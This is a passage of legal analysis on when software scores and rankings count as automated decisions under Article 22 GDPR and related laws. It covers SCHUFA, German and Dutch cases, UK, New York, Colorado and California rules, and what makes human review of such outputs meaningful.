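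Another problem is that lenders may rely more on low scores than on high ones. In the practice that the Wiesbaden court described, a poor score almost always leads the bank to refuse credit, while a good one only lets the application proceed, and the bank then considers collateral and other matters. One could conclude that only poor scores are decisions. This fits the Court's reasoning, since only people with poor scores lost anything because of the score. But then the agency has to know each lender's threshold before it can tell which of its scores are decisions.

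In the hiring example, likewise, the employer draws on the ranking about as strongly as possible for the 950 people below the cut-off, but perhaps not for the 50 on the shortlist.

### Scores that stay inside one organisation

SCHUFA calculated the score and a separate company used it. Many organisations do both, such as an employer that runs ranking software on its own applicants. It is unclear whether the test covers them.

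The wording of the ruling supports a narrow reading, since it requires a third party to which the agency transmits the score. The Court also referred to situations involving three parties when it described the gap in protection. That gap is smaller within one organisation, because the employer both holds the information and takes the decision, so a rejected applicant doesn't have to go back and forth between two companies. Arguably, the ordinary question of whether a human was meaningfully involved in the employer's decision already covers such cases.

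The Court's discussion of the three conditions, however, does not depend on there being two companies. The Court first reached its conclusion from the article's wording, then said that the article's context and purpose, including the gap, corroborated it. Pikamäe noted that Article 22 does not require one body or several to carry out the steps, and that lenders outsource scoring for economic and organisational reasons that vary from case to case. The effect on the applicant is also the same whether one company or two are involved. It would be odd if a bank that bought scores from an agency could remove the automated decision from the process by buying the agency.

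The second view seems to fit the Court's reasons better, though the ruling itself doesn't go that far. The gap in protection remains even within one organisation, because an employer that treats the manager's choice as the decision will conclude that it has no automated decision to explain.

An outside supplier of ranking software may be a controller, or it may only process data on the employer's instructions. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reads *SCHUFA* as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) cites another judgment, *Nacionalinis*, under which companies that each influence how and why data is processed are joint controllers, even if one has a limited role. A supplier and an employer that together decide what the software looks for could therefore share a controller's duties.

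Several commentators expect the reasoning to spread beyond credit. Noguera names health, insurance, housing and employment. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the German think tank cep considers it transferable to other kinds of profiling and possibly to proposals that AI prepares for a human decision-maker. The Court's later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case still concerned a credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract, relying on another company's automated credit assessment, and the dispute was about what that company had to explain.

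### German courts after the judgment

The regional court in Bayreuth applied the test in April 2025. The claimant had applied to one bank after another for consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 or €3,000, and all of them had refused her. She sued the credit agency that had supplied the banks with her scores. The agency replied that it made no decisions. It argued that she would have to prove that one of its customers had relied decisively on a particular score, and that its contracts forbade customers from processing the scores further by automated means.

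LG Bayreuth largely relieved her of that burden. Since customers pay for the scores, the court presumed that they rely on them decisively and left it to the agency to prove otherwise. The agency offered no evidence of how its customers reached their decisions. The court also reasoned that in mass lending it would be highly unusual for a bank to review an application individually after a poor score. It accepted that for larger loans a lender may treat even a good score as one criterion among several.

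The second reason is better than the first. A lender might well pay for a score it finds useful even if the score seldom changes the lender's decisions. But how banks handle small consumer loans is direct evidence that they rely on scores, and the agency was better placed than the claimant to find out whether these banks were exceptions.

The claimant still had to show that a customer had refused her a specific contract. The judge went through the agency's list of enquiries with her, and she excluded some of them herself. For the remaining 19, made between December 2022 and October 2023, the court found that no exception applied. She had no contract with the agency, nobody had argued that she had consented, and the court considered paragraph 31 of the German act inapplicable. The German government had planned a new provision in response to *SCHUFA*, but parliament did not pass it before its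 term ended. The agency also had no procedure that let a person intervene in the calculation of a score.

The court awarded her €3,000 in damages, though she had to pay three quarters of the costs. It also ordered the agency to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. The court found inadmissible her broader claims for a declaration that fully automated scoring was unlawful and an order that the agency stop it, because whether a score is a decision depends on the individual case. The agency may calculate as many scores as it likes, as long as it does not pass on one that significantly affects a customer's decision.

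As this outcome shows, a claimant can win over particular refusals after they have happened but can't prevent the next one, because there is no decision to complain about until a lender relies on the score. The higher regional court in Munich also addressed what claimants must show in OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 08.09.2025* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal in a scoring case. It said that a claimant who wants to stop an agency from using certain characteristics must set out a concrete breach, including which data the agency actually used. That is difficult for someone who has not yet obtained the details of the calculation.

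### Should the provider answer for the lender's reliance?

The best argument for *SCHUFA* is that the score often determines whether an applicant gets a loan. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, an applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs to know why her score is poor, and a right to challenge the bank's last step would help her little. Pikamäe also pointed out that many lenders may use the same score. It is more efficient to let a person correct a mistake in it once, at the source, than to make her dispute it with each lender.

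The main argument against treating the score as the decision is that the agency must then answer for conduct it does not control. It doesn't set the banks' thresholds or train their staff, and it may not know how they use the score. In the Bayreuth case, the agency had prohibited its customers from processing scores automatically, but this did not help it. A company can reasonably ask to know which rules apply to its product before selling it.

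Pikamäe replied that the agency is responsible for producing the score, not for its later use. That is fair about the content of the agency's duties, since an agency can explain a calculation and correct wrong data whatever the bank does. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because under the test the later use determines whether the agency has duties under Article 22 at all.

The objection is weaker in practice than it looks. SCHUFA sells scores for businesses to use in deciding about contracts, so it can expect them to be used that way. An agency can ask its customers what thresholds they apply and make the answer a condition of supply. If it cannot find out, it can assume that some lenders rely strongly on its scores and offer every consumer the same explanation and review. That costs money, and the agency would still need one of the exceptions to score people lawfully. The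 objection has more force for a small supplier whose customers use its scores in ways it did not intend.

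## When does human review make the decision a human one?

An organisation accused of taking a solely automated decision usually replies that a person reviewed the case. The EU Court of Justice did not have to assess such a review in *SCHUFA*, because it applied the word "solely" only to the credit agency's calculation. When one organisation runs both the software and the review, regulators and national courts ask how good the review was. If it was good enough, they treat the decision as human, and Article 22 does not apply.

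### The European guidelines

The EU's data protection authorities set the standard in guidelines known as WP251, which they adopted in revised form in February 2018. Oversight of the decision must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

Each of these elements excludes a different kind of reviewer. The first excludes a manager who clicks "confirm" on every name the software proposes. Authority excludes a junior recruiter who notices that the software has misread a CV but has to follow the ranking anyway. Competence excludes a recruiter who is allowed to depart from the ranking but doesn't know what it measures, and so can't tell when she should. The requirement to consider the relevant data excludes someone who sees only names and ranks.

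Under the 2017 draft of the guidelines, quoted in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019), reviewers should consider "all the available input and output data". A reviewer could do this by going over the same facts as the software. The final wording is broader because it covers relevant data that the software did not use. Suppose a two-year gap in employment lowers an applicant's rank, and her covering letter explains that she was ill. The letter is plainly relevant, but it was not input data if the software never processed it.

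The guidelines also describe software that produces what is in effect a recommendation. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that the decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the recommendation and takes account of other factors. This describes a clear case but leaves the minimum level of review uncertain. A recruiter might check the software's assessment against the CV it was based on, find no fault and adopt it. She has considered no other factor, yet it would be harsh to call her check a token gesture.

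Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna surveyed more than 70 rulings, enforcement decisions and guidance documents up to April 2022 and found that courts often accepted limited human involvement as enough to avoid Article 22. But courts and regulators were also looking more closely at the whole organisation, including its structure, reporting lines and staff training. That makes sense, because even if the recruiter's job description gives her authority, she has little in practice if her boss questions every departure from the ranking.

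### Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a review of this kind in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers sued. Uber's software had flagged suspicious patterns, but the company said employees of its risk team in Kraków had then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the court of appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than a symbolic act, and had not made clear how qualified they were. Article 22 therefore applied, and Uber had to explain the decisions to the drivers.

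The judgment is partly about proof. Uber's employees may have investigated carefully, but Uber didn't give the court enough of the information it had about their work. An employer in the same position would need evidence of what its recruiter did with particular applications, since a general description of the process might not be enough.

In a separate judgment that day, the court held that Ola, another ride-hailing company, used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about allocating work, and had to give its drivers information about them. These scores were produced before rides were allocated, so the judgment, like *SCHUFA* eight months later, shows that an upstream score can bring a process within Article 22.

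Uber's deactivation of drivers later led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and when it deactivated them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

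Uber disputes part of this. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

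Even by Uber's account, the software suspended some drivers before anyone looked at their cases. A later review may make the permanent deactivation a human decision, but by then the driver has lost income. The authority treated the temporary suspension as a separate decision, and no human took part in it.

### The UK's statutory test

British law has expressly required meaningful human involvement since 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions do not apply retroactively. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision".

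These words exclude people who only built the software and people who only handle complaints after the outcome takes effect. But they don't specify which step is the decision.

Anyone assessing the human involvement must also consider how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling". The Act doesn't say why, but the ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may find it difficult to explain or challenge. A recruiter can check for herself whether an applicant has a degree, but she has much less to go on when the software predicts that he will perform poorly because his record resembles those of past employees who did.

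Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating whether human involvement in a described type of case is meaningful. The regulations could give organisations certainty, but the government could also use them to declare a weak form of review sufficient, and courts would ordinarily have to apply that rule.

The same section of the Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Having an officer who could reject each output but never reads any would apparently meet this standard. By contrast, the word "meaningful" in the general rule should mean that an unused opportunity to intervene is not enough.

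The Act allows the police and other law enforcement bodies to withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and a person is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration. This later review replaces safeguards that the affected person would otherwise have had, but it does not make the original decision a human one.

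### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) is the regulator's draft reading of these provisions on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO published it alongside a report on recruitment.

The draft defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that someone or something reaches "after consideration or analysis" and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A ranking of job applicants easily fits this definition, as would many other recommendations.

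However, the ICO excludes software that only applies a rule a human has set. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Kalev and Vranjanin used a similar example to argue that software may simply be carrying out a human decision. The ICO contrasts the business with a lettings platform whose software analyses a person's letting history, ratings from landlords and behaviour, and then allows or blocks the lease. The platform's software takes a decision because it makes a judgement about the person.

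The two examples are easy to tell apart, but the ICO's principle that a decision needs some evaluation or analysis of personal information is less well supported. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna point out that the EU's 1995 Directive covered only processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person, and that the GDPR dropped this restriction. Software that rejects every applicant without a degree does little evaluating, but it determines what happens to each of them. The text of Article 22A gives no obvious reason to exclude these rejections.

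For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says, a person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based

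The list is not exhaustive. Reviewers should apply it to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewers were involved. Occasional spot checks don't suffice, because they leave some decisions unchecked. In the hiring example, the recruiter has not checked 950 of the applications, however carefully she studies the other 50.

Under WP251, the reviewer should consider all relevant data, but the last item on the ICO's list covers only the data and factors on which the decision was based. If the software was never given the covering letter, a recruiter could arguably meet the ICO's criterion without reading the letter. The requirement of an actual impact on the outcome may fill this gap, but clearer wording would help.

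In some of the ICO's examples, the decision is clearly solely automated. Software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predictions of productivity, and nobody reviews the result. A bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. A person will look at the case if the customer challenges the outcome, but this remedy comes too late to make the original decision human.

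In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning, and the ICO concludes that there was meaningful human involvement. That conclusion depends on the manager doing more than confirming that the count has reached the limit, which the system has already calculated. She could, for instance, consider whether the system was faulty or the employee had a good excuse. The ICO doesn't describe her review in any more detail, so organisations could read the example as approving a rather minimal check.

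Under the draft, the person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to someone, while there is still time to change the recommendation. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before the individual case. Entering data for the software to process doesn't count either.

### The earlier question about the decisive step

An organisation could follow all of this and still examine the wrong step. In its earlier guidance on AI, written for the old Article 22, the ICO addressed this problem more directly by telling organisations to identify which step "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the legal or similarly significant effects. In the hiring example, that step is the ranking for the 950 applicants the recruiter never sees, but it may be a different step for the other 50. The ICO also asked which options the system's design "creates or prevents",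 directing attention to choices the final reviewer never gets.

"Overwhelmingly determines" is close to the idea in *SCHUFA* that a score plays a determining role. Under this wording, we assess the effect of a step before the quality of a reviewer. That order seems better, because we can't judge whether a person was involved in a decision until we have identified the decision. Under the new draft, we first consider whether the system is making a decision, but the draft's broad definition could apply to several steps at once, and it offers less help in choosing between them.

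The earlier guidance says that human review should generally come after the automated decision, while the draft says that it must come before the organisation applies the decision. A reviewer can satisfy both by acting after the software has produced its output and before that output affects anyone. Uber's temporary suspensions would fail the draft's requirement if, as the Dutch authority found, they took effect before any person was involved.

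The ICO had not finalised the draft by mid-November 2026. Its consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version was due in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so its wording will matter more than the draft's.

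### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to the conditions in which reviewers work. It consulted on draft guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), addresses both the "designers" who set up a review and the "assessors" who carry it out, and the authority warns in it that the guidance is not a checklist.

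*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), in which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announces the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention, groups the relevant questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. It lists time pressure and an unclear system among the things that can affect a reviewer's decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and the interface must counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An assessor in the Netherlands would therefore have to consider the covering letter even if the software ignored it.

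This improves on a test that looks only at the reviewer, because an employer can give a recruiter full authority and good training, then show her each applicant's rank in large red figures and expect her to finish 50 applications in an hour, or about 70 seconds each. She still has her formal powers but will have trouble using them under these conditions.

The guidance does not say when the outcome of a process counts as a "decision". The announcement acknowledges this and says further work on other key concepts in Article 22 will follow. The guidance can therefore help an employer improve the manager's choice, but not determine whether the software's ranking needs its own review.

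In its October 2024 advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) considered software that selects people for closer examination because they may have broken a rule. It concluded that public bodies may use such software without specific legislation if an official then decides, with meaningful human intervention, whether to take further action. According to the government's summary for the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the person may face consequences only after that intervention.

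Senators asked how this fitted with *SCHUFA*. In its reply to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the government said the authority had applied the judgment to Dutch practice without weakening it. That answer is reasonable where officials make up their own minds, because they then do not rely decisively on the selection and the condition in *SCHUFA* is not met. But the selection may affect someone before an official reaches a view, as when an agency withholds a claimant's benefit payment while the case waits for examination.

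### Wagner's "quasi-automation"

Wagner (2019) calls a process "quasi-automated" if it formally meets the legal requirement for a human but would run much the same without one. The person involved can do little more than rubber-stamp the software's output. Wagner is concerned with liability as well as data protection, since this person may take the blame for a system she doesn't control.

Wagner's examples show how little a reviewer may be able to do. A driver needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control of a partly self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in many emergencies. At borders, software picks out air passengers for police searches. Officers can in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police use the searches to test and calibrate the system. Content moderators at Facebook had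 a few seconds per item, and another algorithm checked their answers for consistency.

The evidence for the border case is weaker than for the others. Wagner relies on conversations with people who know the work and on a general figure for border checks, 12 seconds for a guard to assess a traveller. His argument requires only that such processes be possible, though, and the examples are enough to show that.

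He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

1. Time: the less time the operator has, the more likely the process is quasi-automated.
2. Qualification: the same holds the less qualified she is for the task.
3. Liability: heavy personal liability suggests that the organisation put her there to take the blame.
4. Support: psychological and other support for demanding work counts against quasi-automation.
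5. Adaptation: it is a bad sign if she must adapt to the system when the system should serve her.
6. Information: she needs access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency: she must have the authority to change the decision, and must actually do so regularly.

Time is a useful addition to WP251, and the ICO's five criteria do not mention it. Liability is a more doubtful criterion. Surgeons carry heavy liability because they exercise a great deal of control, so heavy liability alone does not show that someone is rubber-stamping. The better criterion seems to be whether someone is liable for outcomes she had no real chance to change. Wagner likewise argues elsewhere in the article that people with little agency should not carry high levels of liability.

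### Is the requirement in Article 22 at all?

Davis and Schwemer find no interpretive justification for asking whether human involvement is meaningful. The EU text reads "based solely on automated processing" and does not mention meaningful involvement, and the WP251 guidance does not bind the courts.

One reply is that the word "based" already requires the person to contribute something to the decision. Suppose software recommends refusing a loan and a clerk signs the refusal without reading anything. A person has taken the decision, but its only basis is the software's output. Asking whether the clerk contributed anything is therefore the same as asking what the decision was based on. The European Commission's 1992 warning about undue reliance on computers also supports this reading.

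The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify everything in the guidelines. A badly trained clerk who overturns a third of the software's refusals for foolish reasons has influenced the outcomes. Her decisions may be unfair and may breach other rules, but it is hard to call them based solely on automated processing. Competence, time and information are better understood as evidence of whether a reviewer could have contributed anything. In the UK, Parliament has put the word "meaningful" into the statute, so the argument there is about what that word requires.

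### Reviewers who meet the criteria and still defer

The other main objection is practical. Suppose a recruiter has full authority, good training and ten minutes for each application. She reads every document and always recommends the applicants the software ranked highest. Her file could look the same whether she agreed with the software on the merits or assumed it must be right and looked for reasons to agree.

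The ICO requires human review to have an "actual impact on the outcome". The sensible reading is that the reviewer would have changed the recommendation if she had found a good reason to. Read literally, the requirement would make a decision solely automated whenever the reviewer agreed with the software, even if the recommendation was correct. A single file rarely shows whether a reviewer would have changed the recommendation given a good reason.

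Wagner would look across many cases. If a reviewer almost never disagrees with the software, he considers it highly likely that she has too little agency. This test helps when there are many cases and the software often errs, but otherwise it can mislead. If the software errs in 1% of cases, independently of one another, a perfect reviewer has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to correct in 200 cases. Her record would then be the same as that of someone who approved everything. A high override rate could also come from a reviewer who overrides the software at random.

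The criteria identify conditions without which real review is unlikely, and the organisation controls most of them. A regulator can find out how many minutes the recruiter had, which documents she opened and what happened to colleagues who departed from the ranking. If the findings suggest that real review was unlikely, the regulator has little need to investigate her state of mind. Better findings rule out the worst cases but don't show whether she deferred to the ranking. Evidence about how people behave in similar conditions can then make it more or less likely that she did.

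Even a reliable test of this kind would give applicants either all of the specific rights to information, human intervention and contest, or none of them. The applicant in 30th place would lose these rights if the recruiter's review just passed the test, even though the ranking may have strongly influenced the recruiter. Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated processes, which would cover more cases but still require a cutoff. More broadly, he suggests examining what the human and the machine each contributed instead of assigning responsibility to only one of them.

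## How do other laws measure the influence of a recommendation?

Some laws come closer to Wagner's suggestion of looking at what the human and the machine each contributed. Under these laws, a person still makes the final decision, but an organisation has duties if its software contributed enough to the outcome. It is no defence that the manager read the shortlisted applications carefully, because software can influence a careful person too. But the employer can still dispute whether the influence was large enough. The laws differ in how they define "enough" and in who has to determine whether the software's contribution meets that definition.

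### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates the "automated employment decision tool". The tool produces "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, which the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion, so the software needn't play any part in the final choice. In the hiring example, cutting the list to 50 is itself an employment decision, so the difficult question under Article 22 of where the decision is made hardly arises.

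New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to PlainStamp's *NYC Local Law 144*, an unofficial summary, the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool. The law doesn't set a pass mark for the audit, and it doesn't give rejected candidates a right to an explanation of their score or to a review by a person.

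"Substantially assist" could mean almost anything, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the phrase in its rules. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the software's output and considers no other factors
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
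- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

The second condition is precise but easy to get around. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and a work sample 30%. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and the work sample into one "human assessment" with a weight of 60%, the score is no longer the heaviest. Every candidate's total stays the same, but the employer can argue that the law no longer applies. A score and an interview weighted at 50% each also fall outside the second condition.

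Weights are a poor guide to influence. If interviewers give nearly everyone 7 out of 10 while the software's scores range from 1 to 10, the software will largely determine the ranking even when both have the same weight. Many managers also form a general impression from the score and the CV together without assigning weights, so an inspector has none to compare.

### Compliance in New York

The employer decides whether its own tool is covered. Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations*, guidance from an employment law firm, recommends that employers ask whether the technology, the way they use it and the decision they use it for all fall within the definition. It suggests starting with the decision, since this quickly identifies situations the law doesn't cover. This is reasonable advice, but an employer that concludes its tool is not decisive falls outside the law without having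 to report that conclusion to the city or tell applicants about it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) looked at how much of the required information a job-seeker could find. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case.

The researchers did not conclude that the remaining employers had broken the law. An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use such software, because it considers its use outside the definition, or because it is ignoring its duties. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The study is therefore good evidence that the law gave applicants little information, but not of how many employers violated it.

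The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received two. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

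The auditors called the 17 cases potential violations, and proving them would require knowing how each company used its tool. Still, 17 is far more than 1 for the same set of companies. The low number of complaints is easier to explain, because applicants can hardly complain about software that nobody told them about.

As in New York, an employer in the EU makes the first judgment about its own process, in this case whether it is solely automated. But it is easier to establish whether a person read an application than whether the score counted for more than the interview, so an influence test gives the employer more room to choose the answer that suits it.

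### Colorado's "materially influence"

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law covering systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision, could change the outcome and came from an AI system. The law never took effect because the legislature postponed it until June 2026 and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May.

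The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that an organisation uses to "materially influence" consequential decisions in employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other fields. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. To count as materially influencing a decision, the software's output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in it, meaning one that isn't too small to matter. The output must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

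The law firm ZwillGen considers this somewhat narrower than the old standard. Under the old wording, a score only had to be capable of changing the outcome, whereas an employer might now reply that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, so the score had no effect. However, the second condition is ambiguous because it mentions both the outcome and "how" the decision is made, and a ranking can alter how a recruiter works without changing whom she rejects. The stricter reading requires someone to work out what would have happened without the software, while the looser one covers the employer as soon as the ranking changes its procedure.

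The act excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. An employer probably couldn't avoid the act by calling its ranking a way of organising applications, since the act names ranking as a form of influence, and a related exclusion for organising information doesn't apply to a system whose ranking materially influences the outcome. The exclusion is more worrying for summaries. Suppose software writes a paragraph about each applicant and leaves out one person's most relevant job, and the recruiter, unaware of that job, rejects him. The employer has a reasonable argument that the act doesn't apply because the summary contains no score or rank, even though the omission may be why he was rejected.

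Much now depends on rules from Colorado's attorney general, who in August 2026 proposed two possible meanings of "de minimis" and asked the public which to adopt. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that the lower threshold excluded only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect. A factor would not be trivial merely because other factors mattered more. In New York, by contrast, a score can fall outside the rules because it is one criterion among several.

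Both versions included a presumption, which Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes. The state would presume that the software materially influenced a decision if three conditions were met. First, the software scored, ranked or classified the person, or limited the available options. Second, the decision-maker reviewed the output, or the employer used it to screen what she saw. Third, the outcome was consistent with the output. The employer would then have to show otherwise, and could do so with evidence that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before she saw the output.

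This is a sensible way to handle an otherwise hard question. The applicant in 700th place benefits from the presumption, and the employer can't produce an earlier judgment about her because nobody formed one. For the 50 people on the shortlist, the employer could ask the recruiter to write her assessments before seeing the ranks. It isn't obvious whether rejecting the applicant in 30th place was consistent with his rank, since he was in the top 3% of 1,000 applicants but well outside the top five.

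On 6 October, ahead of a hearing scheduled for 26 October, the attorney general's department published a revised draft. According to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), the new draft uses a standard closer to California's, which depends on human involvement, but keeps a rebuttable presumption. If the final rules do the same, a careful review by a person might again take a process outside the law. That would be hard to reconcile with the act, whose definition of influence concerns the software's effect and doesn't mention the quality of the review. Enforcement of the act also depends on the outcome of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

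A covered employer in Colorado must tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) quotes an example notice from the August draft, in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. An employer in New York could argue that the law there doesn't cover an equally weighted score.

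The applicant may also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". So human review is a remedy in Colorado, as under Article 22, but the applicant can request it even if a person made the original decision. She can't sue under the act if the employer refuses, because only the attorney general can enforce it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the legislature for this.

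### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed a broad influence test and later dropped it. According to LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024), its 2023 proposal covered any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". In March 2024, CPPA (2024) proposed covering technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The version published that November explained that this meant being a "key factor" in the human's decision.

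The CPPA's final regulations cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. The second phrase means that a business "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. The test is therefore whether a human is involved, not how much the output influences the decision. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

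This test is much closer to the EU and UK tests of human involvement than to Colorado's statute. The regulations would not cover a process in which a recruiter understands the ranking, reads everything and nearly always follows the ranking. Under the November 2024 draft, the same ranking would probably have been a key factor. The final version is easier for businesses to apply, but it no longer covers cases in which software influences a conscientious reviewer.

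It also brings back the problem of locating the decision. In the hiring example, the ranking seems to have replaced human judgment for the 950 applicants below the cut-off, because nobody analysed anything about them. An employer could say that the only decision was whom to hire and that the manager was fully involved in it. The first reading is better, because someone who has never seen an application can't have reviewed the output about it together with other relevant information.

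The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025), but businesses that already used such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. According to Mondaq's *The CPPA Finalizes Rules on ADMT, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a covered business must give notice before using the technology for a significant decision and explain the logic and the output to anyone who asks. It must also let people opt out, except in certain cases, which CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* says include hiring decisions. A job applicant may therefore be able to find out how the software ranked her but not to refuse the ranking.

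### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a separate law on software that helps to discipline or dismiss workers. It applies from 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets two thresholds. An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

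The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase. Employers have a reason to read the phrase narrowly, because an employer that relies primarily on the software to dismiss a worker must say so in a written notice to that worker.

However, the legislature handled this better than New York did. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. The court in Bayreuth similarly left the credit agency to prove that banks did not rely decisively on its scores. The employer knows what its managers did and can keep records of it, while a dismissed worker usually lacks both that knowledge and the records.

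The corroboration requirement is weaker because a person may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner missed half of a worker's parcels, both her productivity score and the log behind it will make her look slow, and a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree. The penalty is also small, at $500 per violation, although courts can order other relief.

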